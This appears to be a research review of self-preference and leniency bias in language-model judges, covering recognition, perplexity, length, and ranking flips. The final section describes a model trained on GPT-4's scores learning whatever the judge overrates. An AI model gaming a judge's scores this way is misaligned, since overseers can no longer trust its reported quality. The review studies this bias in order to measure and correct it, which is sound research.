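*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers. The judges checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For coding problems, a program determined the correct verdicts by running tests. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed an answer that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

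They also asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. On medical conversations the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, they were too close to distinguish. The coding result fits the recognition hypothesis, but recognition may not be the cause. A model may claim code as its own because the code looks right to it, and pass the code for the same reason.

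Two other results count against recognition. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were about equally uncertain when voting on their own inferior answers and on other models' inferior answers. A judge that recognised and favoured its own work should have been more certain when voting on its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues also reran an experiment by Mahbub and Feng, who had tried to disguise authorship with synonyms and paraphrases. Against the same baseline, only one of the three judges, Llama 4 Scout, had any excess preference for its own wrong answers (6.5 percentage points).

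The other result comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the average rank the other seven judges gave it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, 2.94 positions.

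The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the name of the model shown beside each answer. If recognition caused the preference, showing the names should have strengthened it, but it fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. This seems to contradict the result with "own" and "other" labels, but a "your own" label identifies the judge's answer directly, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies it only if the judge recognises the name as its own.

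### Familiarity and perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour text they find familiar, and that their own text is simply the most familiar. They measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

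where pᵢ is the probability of token i. This is the same as 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

Suppose someone asks how your weekend was, and a model gives each of the four words in "It was really nice" a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is 2. If the reply is instead "It was really damp" and the last word has a probability of 1/32, the four probabilities multiply to 1/256. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. One unexpected word has doubled the perplexity, though the second reply may be more interesting.

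Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on the Chatbot Arena conversations they had used to measure self-preference. For each pair of replies, they calculated the difference in perplexity for the judge, then grouped pairs with similar differences. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first reply. Four of the six open models tested favoured the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in an additional test.

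They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges picked their own replies about as often as other models' replies. Every judge's own replies also had lower perplexity on average, so familiarity could explain the preference in these four models even if they did not recognize their own replies.

Noise in the human votes weakens the comparison between the judge and people. If predictable replies are also better on average, a judge may seem to favour low-perplexity replies too strongly just because it makes fewer mistakes than the voters. The comparison between a judge's own replies and other models' replies doesn't have this problem because it uses no human votes.

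Familiarity also doesn't explain every case. Pombal and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, the self-preference ratio within each group should be about 1. In the group with the lowest perplexity, it was 0.94 for simple instructions and 1.03 for medical conversations, but 1.48 for code (95% range 1.10 to 2.61). The ranges for the other groups of coding answers are too wide to be useful.

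Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as an explanation. Each of their models tended to make certain choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet on average the judges did not favour their own selections. But the researchers did not measure perplexity, and every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so only the combination of ideas could be familiar. That may not have the same effect as familiar wording.

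Language models build text mostly from words to which they assign high probability, and models trained on similar data tend to assign high probability to the same words. People make odd word choices, leave sentences unfinished and mention things that are hard to predict. A judge that favours familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, should therefore prefer fluent text from almost any model to human talk. It should give its own text no further advantage at the same perplexity. Laurito and colleagues found something close to this for product descriptions.

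The prediction is less clear for casual dialogue, because much human conversation is predictable too. Replies such as "sure" or "I'm fine, thanks" may have low perplexity in context. When GPT-4 assessed SODA conversations, it marked down such replies as unengaging, so it was not simply rewarding predictable words.

Nobody has tested the explanation on GPT-4 itself. Developers could get probabilities for the words GPT-4 produced, and Panickssery and colleagues used these to calculate its preference scores. But calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in a text supplied to the model, and Wataoka and colleagues could not get these from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They used Llama models instead, which helps only if GPT-4 responds to familiar text in the same way. OpenAI no longer generally offers the 2023 versions of GPT-4, so outside researchers can't easily settle the question now.

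### A shared idea of a good answer

A model's training shapes both how it writes and how it judges. If GPT-4 has learned that a good answer states its assumptions first, it will write answers that way and score similar answers higher, without needing to identify who wrote them. Liu and colleagues suggested this to explain G-Eval's higher scores for GPT-3.5's summaries, and Wataoka and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-4. Wataoka and colleagues read cases where GPT-4 preferred its own reply and people did not, and often found a difference in style but no clear factual error.

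The medical rankings fit this explanation well. Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, so a model could not appear biased just because it wrote better answers. All eight judges still favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall. This preference did not depend on the scoring criteria the researchers supplied. On 100 questions ranked without any criteria, the average preference was 1.26 positions.

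Such a preference is not always a mistake. If models differ in what they rate as useful, and each writes answers that fit its own criteria, each will rank its own answers higher than the other models do. Deciding which criteria are right requires an outside standard, and the doctors recruited to review the answers had not finished.

Code can be checked against an outside standard, so it can show when a shared idea of quality leads a judge into error. A misreading of the problem that leads a model to write faulty code may also lead it to pass that code as a judge. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the criteria that its own code had failed, but only 2% of those that unrelated models' code had failed. This is partly because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But when GPT-5 was compared with three models of similar ability, on tests that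 both models had failed, it was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own faulty code.

If a judge favours text from models that share its idea of quality, it should also favour text from its own family, since related models have similar training. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favour a related model's answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests the role of training more directly and reports that self-preference is affected by both the style of the responses and the data used in a judge's later training.

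COSMO learned to imitate the way GPT-3.5 writes everyday conversation, so its text may have features that GPT-4 rates highly. But if people also like those features, GPT-4's ratings will match theirs and show no preference based on the source of the text, which is roughly what the SODA results look like.

### Length, restatement and position

GPT-4's turns on the hard SOTOPIA tasks were 2.7 times as long as people's (45.5 words against 16.8). Zhou and colleagues observed that GPT-4 always restated what its partner had said before answering, while people usually just answered. If a friend says they are cold and want to share the blanket, GPT-4 might first restate both points. The researchers compare this to active listening, a technique for showing a speaker that you have understood. They suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 too eager to help.

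A judge could easily mistake restatement and length for quality. Restating a partner's words makes a reply look attentive and relevant, and a longer reply has more room for detail. A judge that rewards these features would favour GPT text over human dialogue even if it could not identify which text came from GPT.

Evidence from other settings suggests that length can matter a great deal. Among the medical answers, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length went with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, after they adjusted for the judge, question, writer and order of the answers. When the eight models played doctors in conversations with a simulated patient, doubling the length of the doctor's text went with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places. Some of this gain must be deserved, because a longer medical answer can cover more, and completeness was one of the criteria.

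Ansari and colleagues summarise another medical study, by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which model judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human-written ones. This preference depended more on the answers' length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written them. Long answers still got high scores when the researchers attached them to unrelated questions, although a judge assessing content should have failed them.

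SOTOPIA's scores show no such effect. Despite the difference in length, GPT-4 scored the characters it played about the same as those played by people for believability, and lower for goal completion. However, the believability averages were close to the maximum, and goals such as a target price have a fairly definite outcome that extra words don't change.

Length cannot explain every preference for GPT text either. In the news summaries that the SODA warning is based on, the human-written and GPT-3.5 summaries were almost the same length, but G-Eval still scored GPT-3.5's slightly higher. Spiliopoulou and colleagues still found self-preference after controlling for length.

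Self-preference can even fall as length increases. Ansari and colleagues found that judges showed less self-preference on single answers that were longer than usual for the model, but more on conversations that were longer than usual. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference on long coding answers than on short ones, a small increase with length on medical conversations, and no clear trend on simple instructions. So length, which many judges reward in anyone's text, explains only some of the credit they give their own.

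The experiments provide less evidence about politeness and explicit structure, such as numbered lists, because none of these researchers varied them separately. The closest evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues, who report that in medical conversations, judges scored their own answers especially generously on criteria grouped under the theme of communication. That estimate is very uncertain, and they found no such effect in a separate category for communication quality.

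A text's position in the prompt has nothing to do with who wrote it, so when the order is balanced, position bias can only hide a preference, as in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the order of the summaries, GPT-4 changed its answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. On XSUM, GPT-4's average preference score for its own summaries was 0.705, and it picked its own in 77% of the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders.

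### Observations that would separate the causes

The explanations overlap because a model's own text is usually familiar to it, meets its criteria, and has the length and style that its training encouraged. Researchers can separate the explanations only by changing one of these properties while keeping the others fixed.

| Test | If recognition is the cause | If familiarity is the cause | If shared criteria or surface features are the cause |
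|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the author labels on the same texts | the preference follows the label | no change | no change |
| Compare the judge's own text with other text of equal perplexity | its own text still gains | no gain | its own text may still gain |
| Have unrelated models compare GPT text with human text | they show less preference than GPT-4 | they prefer GPT text too | they prefer GPT text if they reward the same things |
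| Make a person's reply longer or more like GPT-4's in style | no gain, unless the judge mistakes it for its own | it gains if perplexity falls | it gains |

Researchers have run the first test on GPT-4 only with news summaries. Its preference changed with the label on one dataset and barely changed on the other. The second test showed no gain for four of six open models but some gain on code, and nobody could run it on GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues' experiment is in effect the third test. Unrelated models chose GPT-4's product descriptions about as often as GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 recognising its own text can't be the main cause of that preference.

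The fourth test is the most relevant to social dialogue, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran it. A researcher could add a sentence to human turns from SOTOPIA that restates the partner's last remark, and could shorten GPT-4's turns to about 17 words and remove the restatements. Both a judge and human annotators would then score the original and edited versions. If the judge's scores changed much more than the annotators', the judge would be rewarding style. If not, the researcher could compare the perplexity of the two versions under an open model to see whether the edits had changed familiarity at all.

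## Human-written and generated dialogue on other benchmarks

Several research teams have had both people and model judges rate the same dialogue, some written by people and some by models. Newer judges were lenient too in these studies, but it is less clear whether they favour generated dialogue. In the most direct comparison below, an OpenAI judge was somewhat more lenient towards GPT-5.2's replies than towards therapists', but the two sets of replies differed greatly in quality.

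### Agreement with people on JUDGE-BENCH

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models as judges, including GPT-4o, on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings that covers tasks such as translation, summarising and dialogue. All 11 agreed more closely with human raters on human language than on machine-generated text. The researchers take this as a sign that models are biased towards their own output.

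GPT-4's agreement with human ratings is weak evidence about whether it favours text from GPT models, because correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. In the four dialogue datasets with graded ratings, the human and generated texts also came from different tasks.

| Dataset | Who wrote the replies | What people rated | GPT-4o's correlation with people | One rater's correlation with the average rating | Agreement between raters (alpha) |
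|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | people | whether the reply plausibly belongs | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Switchboard (phone calls) | people | whether the reply plausibly belongs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Persona Chat | people and models | four qualities, such as naturalness | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Topical-Chat | people and models | four qualities, such as naturalness | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

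People agree much more about whether a reply belongs in a conversation than about how natural or interesting it is, so a judge can match their ratings more closely on whether it belongs, whoever wrote it. DailyDialog and Switchboard seem to be the only datasets of purely human language with ratings on a scale. GPT-4o's correlation averaged 0.68 on these two and 0.48 on the other 13, but the task clearly matters a great deal, since correlations on those 13 ranged from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for mathematical reasoning.

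The Topical-Chat result is also puzzling. GPT-4 reached 0.588 on ratings from the same source in the G-Eval test. Mehri and Eskenazi, who collected those ratings, reported much better agreement between raters than an alpha of 0.08 suggests. The prompt or the handling of the ratings may explain some of the difference.

The judges were sometimes strict with generated text. On DICES, where people rated the safety of chatbot replies, GPT-4o agreed with those ratings less often than expected by chance (kappa between −0.20 and −0.24). Bavaresco and colleagues found that models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe".

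### Why correlations can point either way

SOTOPIA's correlations point in the opposite direction, since most were lower for characters played by people. Neither pattern needs a bias to explain it. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus a random error. If the human scores have a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of e, then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

If the judge's error is 2 points, its correlation with the human scores is 0.71 when those scores have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.45 when the standard deviation is 1. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, and the second correlation is lower only because the texts differ less in quality.

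In SOTOPIA, people played only the hardest tasks, which may have narrowed the range of their scores. On other benchmarks, the generated text may have the narrower range. When GPT-4 rated more than 120,000 of GPT-3.5's replies for SODA-EVAL, it gave 81% of them the top score. When replies vary so little, even a good judge will struggle to rank them as people do.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The SOTOPIA sample includes at least 42 human-played characters. With 42, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.70. With 100 replies, as in DailyDialog and Switchboard, the interval is 0.34 to 0.63.

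### Two versions of the same role-play

A fairer test keeps the conversation the same and changes only the author of the reply. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) does this with a scripted negotiation exercise from a company that sells communication training. A small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on 90 of the company's scenarios, wrote an alternative to the scripted reply for each of 23 turns. Thirty-eight people, each seeing about half the turns, chose between the two unlabelled replies and later rated both. In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half chose the generated reply.

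Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best of the four judges tested. Its ratings of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.632 on the human-written replies and −0.001 on the generated ones. This resembles JUDGE-BENCH's pattern, but weaker judges tended to show the reverse. Llama 3.1's naturalness ratings, for example, had a correlation of −0.178 on human-written replies and 0.302 on generated ones.

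With only 23 replies of each kind, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.41 and 0.41 even if the true correlation were zero. The gap between Gemini's two figures is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is one of many comparisons across four judges and six qualities, so it could still be due to chance. When the researchers put six rated examples in the prompt, Gemini's correlation on generated replies rose to 0.659, apparently because the examples showed how people used the scale.

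Gemini also compared the replies in pairs. Lu and colleagues repeated each comparison 50 times in random order, and the share of verdicts for the generated reply correlated at 0.656 with the share of people who chose it. In three further scenarios, which people did not rate, Gemini consistently preferred the human-written replies. Gemini therefore had no overwhelming preference for machine-written dialogue. This fits the SODA paper's finding that GPT-4 chose COSMO over human-written replies about as often as people did. However, the role-play study used no GPT model, and replies from a stronger model than a small Llama might have produced a different result.

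### Therapists' replies and GPT-5.2's

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, in emotional support. Using transcripts of real therapy sessions in German, it compares what the therapist said at emotionally charged moments with replies GPT-5.2 wrote to the client at the same points. Eleven mental health professionals rated ten pairs of replies without knowing the source of each. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the same ten pairs.

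On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts gave the therapists' replies an average of 3.52 and GPT-5.2's replies 5.30. The judge's averages were 4.47 and 6.65. The table shows the judge's leniency towards each source.

| Quality | Leniency towards therapists | Leniency towards GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | +0.29 | +1.15 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | +0.91 | +1.27 |
| Collaboration | +0.62 | +1.09 |
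| Freedom from counterproductive elements | +2.02 | +1.90 |
| Overall | +0.95 | +1.35 |

The judge scored both the therapists' and GPT-5.2's replies more leniently than the experts did, and was 0.40 points more lenient towards GPT-5.2. The experts preferred GPT-5.2 by 1.78 points, and the judge widened that gap to 2.18. An OpenAI judge that favoured a related model could produce this difference, but a judge with no source preference would produce the same averages if it spread its scores 22% more widely than the experts did. The sample is also so small that scoring a single therapist's reply 4 points too low on every quality would account for the difference.

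Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge ranks replies reliably, because its ratings on the four qualities correlated with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.86. If these figures combine GPT-5.2's replies with the therapists', the large gap in ratings between the two groups could explain most of that agreement. For example, if the experts rated all ten of GPT-5.2's replies above all ten of the therapists', a judge that gave every GPT-5.2 reply a 7 and every therapist's reply a 4 would have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the experts, even though it didn't distinguish between replies from the same source.

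GPT-5.2's replies were also longer than the therapists', averaging 84 words against 30 across all 320 moments in the study. But length can't explain most of the judge's preference, because GPT-4.1-mini's replies averaged only 33 words and scored 6.23, against 4.67 for the therapists. The judge also scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost as high as GPT-5.2 (6.47 against 6.53), which gives no sign of a strong preference for its own family, though no experts rated Claude's replies for comparison.

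The comparison was probably unfair to the therapists. They were speaking face to face, where a short remark, a nod or a tone of voice can convey a lot, and a transcript loses most of that. But in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists rated models' answers above therapists' written ones for clarity, respect and supportiveness. A judge that prefers generated text on such questions may simply agree with people.

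### How lenient newer judges are

In a much larger study, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) measured the leniency of four newer judges. They used 1,000 messages from people seeking support, each with one reply from a counselling dataset and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without knowing who had written them. The judges rated the same replies, and the researchers excluded each judge's scores for replies written by the same model or a closely related one. The table shows how far the judges' averages were above or below the experts'.

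| Judge | Empathy | Guidance | Informativeness | Safety | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.82 | +0.77 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.70 | +0.49 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.44 |
| o4-mini | +0.58 | +0.44 | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.64 | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.20 |

GPT-4o was the most lenient judge. It overrated empathy by about 20% of the length of the scale, which is within the range by which GPT-4 overrated the believability of the models in SOTOPIA (17% to 38%). For safety, the experts' average score was already about 4.7 out of 5, so no judge could exceed it by more than about 0.3 points on average, and the small figures don't show that the judges were accurate.

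The published averages also allow a small test of whether GPT-4o favours models from its own family. Across the seven qualities, experts gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 4.63 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.65. GPT-4o gave them 4.95 and 4.96, so it did not favour GPT-4o-mini. However, both of its scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a preference to show.

GPT-4o's scoring of the human-written replies is harder to establish. The published averages imply that the experts gave these replies about 3.1, lower than any of the nine models, and that GPT-4o gave them about 4.4. If so, GPT-4o scored human writing about 1.3 points higher than the experts did, but scored the other companies' models and GPT-4o-mini only about 0.4 points higher. This is the opposite of a preference for generated text, though part of the difference could arise because GPT-4o used a narrower range of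 scores.

Badawi and colleagues print two sets of averages for Claude as judge, which differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the three weakest models. Errors of that size in GPT-4o's averages could reverse the result of this calculation. Some of the "human" replies also came from a dataset whose creators had used ChatGPT to rephrase its counselling sessions.

Few studies compare human and GPT dialogue that people rated equally, which is necessary to measure whether a judge favours one source. In both mental health studies, the experts rated the human replies much lower. SOTOPIA's believability scores come closer to meeting this condition, but they cover only a few dozen characters.

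### Can GPT-4 tell people from models in a transcript?

If GPT-4 favours its own dialogue because it recognises it, it should be able to identify that dialogue as machine-written. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested this with 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which a person questions an unseen partner and decides whether it is human. Half the partners were people, and the rest were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4 read one transcript at a time and judged whether the partner was human.

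| Partner in the transcript | GPT-4 called it human | Student readers called it human |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 34.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 with the most convincing prompt | 70.9% | 78% |
| ELIZA | 0% | 15% |

GPT-4 correctly told people from models only 36.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The people who had asked the questions were right 64.8% of the time. GPT-4 detected real differences between people and models but often mislabelled which was which. The 109 students who read the same transcripts also judged the best GPT-4 partner more human than actual people, but by a smaller margin.

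These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 favours its own dialogue because it recognises it, at least when it scores one conversation at a time. They suggest that a bias could instead arise if GPT-4 mistakes GPT text for human conversation, since it might then rate the text as more natural. SOTOPIA's believability scores showed little sign of this, but the settings differ. In the Turing test, the models were told to pass as people, and GPT-4 had to identify the speaker rather than rate the conversation.

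GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when Rathi and colleagues showed it 50 transcripts one after another and kept its earlier answers in view. They did not tell it which answers were right. A judge that scores many conversations in a single session may therefore distinguish authors better than one that starts afresh each time.

### Do GPT judges find the same faults?

SODA-EVAL provides a way to check whether related models judge dialogue by the same standard. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4's list of faults in SODA conversations to test other judges, including GPT-3.5, which had written the conversations. They checked by hand how often each judge's explanation covered all the faults in a reply. GPT-3.5's explanations covered them all for 36% of faulty replies, compared with 27% to 29% for three open models. When the researchers ignored faults of engagement, such as vague or unhelpful replies,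 the figures rose to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 62% to 64% for the open models.

The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 did better on engagement because it probably learned from similar data to GPT-4. If so, GPT judges may tend to rate the same replies as dull. But GPT-3.5 had no such advantage on overall scores, where its Spearman correlation with GPT-4 was 0.298, about the same as Llama-3-8B's 0.305.

### The judges that replaced GPT-4 in SOTOPIA

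Researchers who use SOTOPIA have gradually moved to newer judges. In 2025, Goel and Zhu still used GPT-4, while *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* used mainly GPT-4o. *SocialGym* used Qwen3.8-27B in 2026.

The evidence for using GPT-4o as a SOTOPIA judge is still the 2023 comparison with human ratings, which tested GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The mental health study measured GPT-4o's leniency on single replies and on a different scale, so researchers can't correct SOTOPIA scores by subtracting its figures.

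A newer judge may not agree closely with people either. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, on 50 samples from DailyDialog. With so few samples, the true correlations could be from about 0.07 to 0.57.

A change of scale can also make a judge look lenient. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses SOTOPIA's seven dimensions but lists the financial one as running from 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5. This raises the lowest possible overall average from −30/7 to −25/7 and the highest from 40/7 to 45/7. A reader would have to check which scale the judge actually used before comparing such scores with the 2023 human ratings.

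## When the bias changes a ranking or a trained model

A biased judge can still put systems in the right order if the differences between them are larger than the bias. Training is riskier, because a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

### The condition for a flip

Suppose that human-written replies have an average quality of Q₁, a GPT model's replies have an average of Q₂, and the human-written ones are better by d = Q₁ − Q₂. With enough replies for the noise to average out, the judge gives the human writing Q₁ + L and the GPT text Q₂ + L + S. The human writing's lead in the judge's scores is then

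(Q₁ + L) − (Q₂ + L + S) = d − S

Leniency (L) cancels, as in a pairwise comparison, if the judge is equally lenient towards both. The order flips only if the source preference (S) exceeds the true gap (d).

Suppose a judge adds 1 point to every reply out of leniency and another 0.5 to replies from GPT models. If the human-written replies deserve an average of 7.0 and the GPT replies 6.6, the judge gives them 8.0 and 8.1, and the GPT model wrongly comes first. If the GPT replies deserve only 6.2, the judge gives them 7.7, and the human writing stays ahead, though its lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. So GPT-4 could have a mild self-preference and still rank people above its own characters, as it did on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, where people led by more than a point.

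If the judge favours both systems, their ranking is affected only by the difference in how much it overrates each. GPT-4 might therefore rank two models distilled from GPT-3.5 correctly while overrating both. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when two strong systems are close, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

### What a compressed scale does to the gap

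If the human writing's true lead is d, and the judge shrinks quality differences by a factor b between 0 and 1 and favours GPT text by S points, the lead in the judge's scores is b × d − S. Without the source preference (S = 0), the judge shrinks the lead but can't reverse it.

Compression does make a flip easier, because the source preference S now has to exceed only b × d. In the example that did not flip, the true gap d was 0.8. A slope b of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4, which is less than the source preference of 0.5, so the GPT model now comes first. Compression also makes chance reversals more likely. Suppose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point and each system has 100 scores. Chance would then reverse a gap of 0.4 about 0.2% of the time. If the judge halves the gap and the noise stays the same, that rises to about 8%.

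A recent benchmark has a scale of this kind. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each settle everyday matters, such as splitting a bill, with the same partner model. Both agents then separately recorded the agreed plan. A program checked that the records matched and met both sides' private conditions, and a judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, checked that the conversation supported the plan. Conversations that passed both checks counted as verified successes. The same judge also gave SOTOPIA's goal ratings.

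Twelve of the 13 models had average goal ratings between 9.12 and 9.75, but their verified success rates ranged from 50% to 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but a much lower verified success rate (52% against 83%). The narrow range of ratings can't have caused that reversal by itself. The judge rated how well the conversation seemed to go, and 36% of the conversations it rated 8 or higher failed the checks.

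Qwen3.8-Max ranked itself fourth on goals, although it came seventh on verified success. The scores are so close together that a self-preference of just over 0.1 points would be enough to lift it three places. A little noise would have the same effect, so the ranking isn't evidence that Qwen favours itself.

### Training a small model on GPT-4's ratings

In their G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues warned that language models might reinforce their own habits if developers used scores from a language-model judge as a training reward. A year later, in the SOTOPIA-π experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to train Mistral-7B in three steps, then had people check the result.

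1. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios and private goals from short prompts about social life. From "Travel without food", for example, it wrote a road trip on which one friend wants to press on and the other wants to turn back for food. Each round of training used 100 tasks, and nobody checked them by hand.
2. Ten pairs of characters talked through each task. Either GPT-4 played both characters or the Mistral model did.
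3. GPT-4 rated how far each character had achieved its goal. The researchers kept the better-rated conversations and fine-tuned Mistral to reproduce the turns in them.

Wang and colleagues trained one version of Mistral on GPT-4's conversations, which is known as behaviour cloning. They kept at least the two best conversations for each character in every task, and others that passed a threshold. They trained a second version on the top fifth of Mistral's own conversations, which they call self-reinforcement. A third version went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement.

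Each tested model talked with GPT-3.5 in 28 episodes on SOTOPIA's 14 hard tasks. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the episodes, and the annotators did not know which character the tested model had played. The differences in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Goal score from people | Goal score from GPT-4 | Difference on goals | Average difference on all seven dimensions |
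|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.89 | 3.25 | +0.36 | +0.84 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.32 | 3.96 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Cloning only | 3.55 | 4.82 | +1.27 | +0.74 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 4.29 | 5.71 | +1.42 | +0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.08 | 4.21 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 5.89 | +0.64 | +0.82 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained model only 0.18 points below GPT-4 itself, while people rated it 0.96 points below. GPT-4 was 0.78 points more lenient towards the trained model than towards its own characters. The ranking stayed the same because this difference was smaller than the 0.96-point gap.

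The ranking of another pair did reverse. People put GPT-3.5 ahead of the cloned model by 0.53 points, but GPT-4 put the cloned model ahead by 0.61, because it was 1.14 points more lenient towards that model than towards GPT-3.5. A researcher with only GPT-4's scores would have concluded that a 7-billion-parameter model had overtaken GPT-3.5 after one round of imitation.

With 28 episodes per model, these figures are rough. Even the gap of 0.96 in the human ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). When GPT-4 rated 140 episodes on the hard tasks, it scored its own characters 0.58 higher, so the gap of 0.18 was probably small partly by chance. On the full set of 90 tasks, however, it gave both models the same score, 7.62.

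GPT-4 also became worse at telling the trained model's good episodes from its bad ones. Its goal scores correlated with people's at 0.86 for characters played by GPT-4 and for the self-reinforced model, 0.73 for the cloned model, and 0.58 for the model that had both kinds of training.

### Family preference or optimisation against one judge

There are two plausible reasons why GPT-4 overrated the trained models. It may favour them because they learned to write like GPT-4, which would be family preference. Or the training may have exploited GPT-4's mistakes as a judge, whatever their cause.

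Selecting conversations by a judge's scores favours those it overrates, even if the judge has no source preference. All the candidates for self-reinforcement came from the same Mistral model, so extra credit for one kind of author would be the same for each of them and could not affect which ones the researchers kept. The judge's errors on individual conversations could. Suppose that quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the top fifth of conversations score an average of 2.8 points above the mean, of which about 1.8 points are quality and 1.0 is error. A model can't learn purely random error, but if the judge consistently overrates something, such as a cheerful ending, the selected conversations will contain more of it and the model will learn to produce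 it.

The self-reinforced model is the most informative case because it was not trained on GPT-4 text. GPT-4's overrating of its goals still rose from 0.36 to 0.64 points, as the optimisation explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, because a rise of 0.28 amounts to about 8 points across 28 episodes, which a few unusual conversations could produce. It also does not completely rule out family preference. If GPT-4 gave higher ratings to Mistral's most GPT-like conversations, the model could have become more like GPT-4 in style without being trained on its text.

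Cloning increased the overrating more than self-reinforcement did. It added 0.91 points when applied to the untrained model and 0.78 when added to self-reinforcement, whereas self-reinforcement added only 0.28 without cloning and 0.15 with it. Family preference would predict this, but the comparison isn't clean, because GPT-4 had also selected the conversations used for cloning, and cloning improved the model more. The inflation differed less relative to the size of the improvement. People confirmed 61% of the self-reinforced model's improvement in GPT-4's scores (0.43 points out of 0.71), 42% of the cloned model's and 57% of the combined model's.

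Two other features of the table count against a general preference for GPT-like text. GPT-4 overrated its own characters' goals by only half as much as the cloned model's, and GPT-3.5's hardly at all. And across all seven dimensions, its leniency was about the same before and after training. The inflation grew on goals, the one dimension that the researchers had used to select the training conversations. (Believability scores were already close to 10, so a preference would have had less room to appear there.)

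On balance, optimisation explains these results better. Wang and colleagues also describe the gap as growing while training optimised GPT-4's goal scores.

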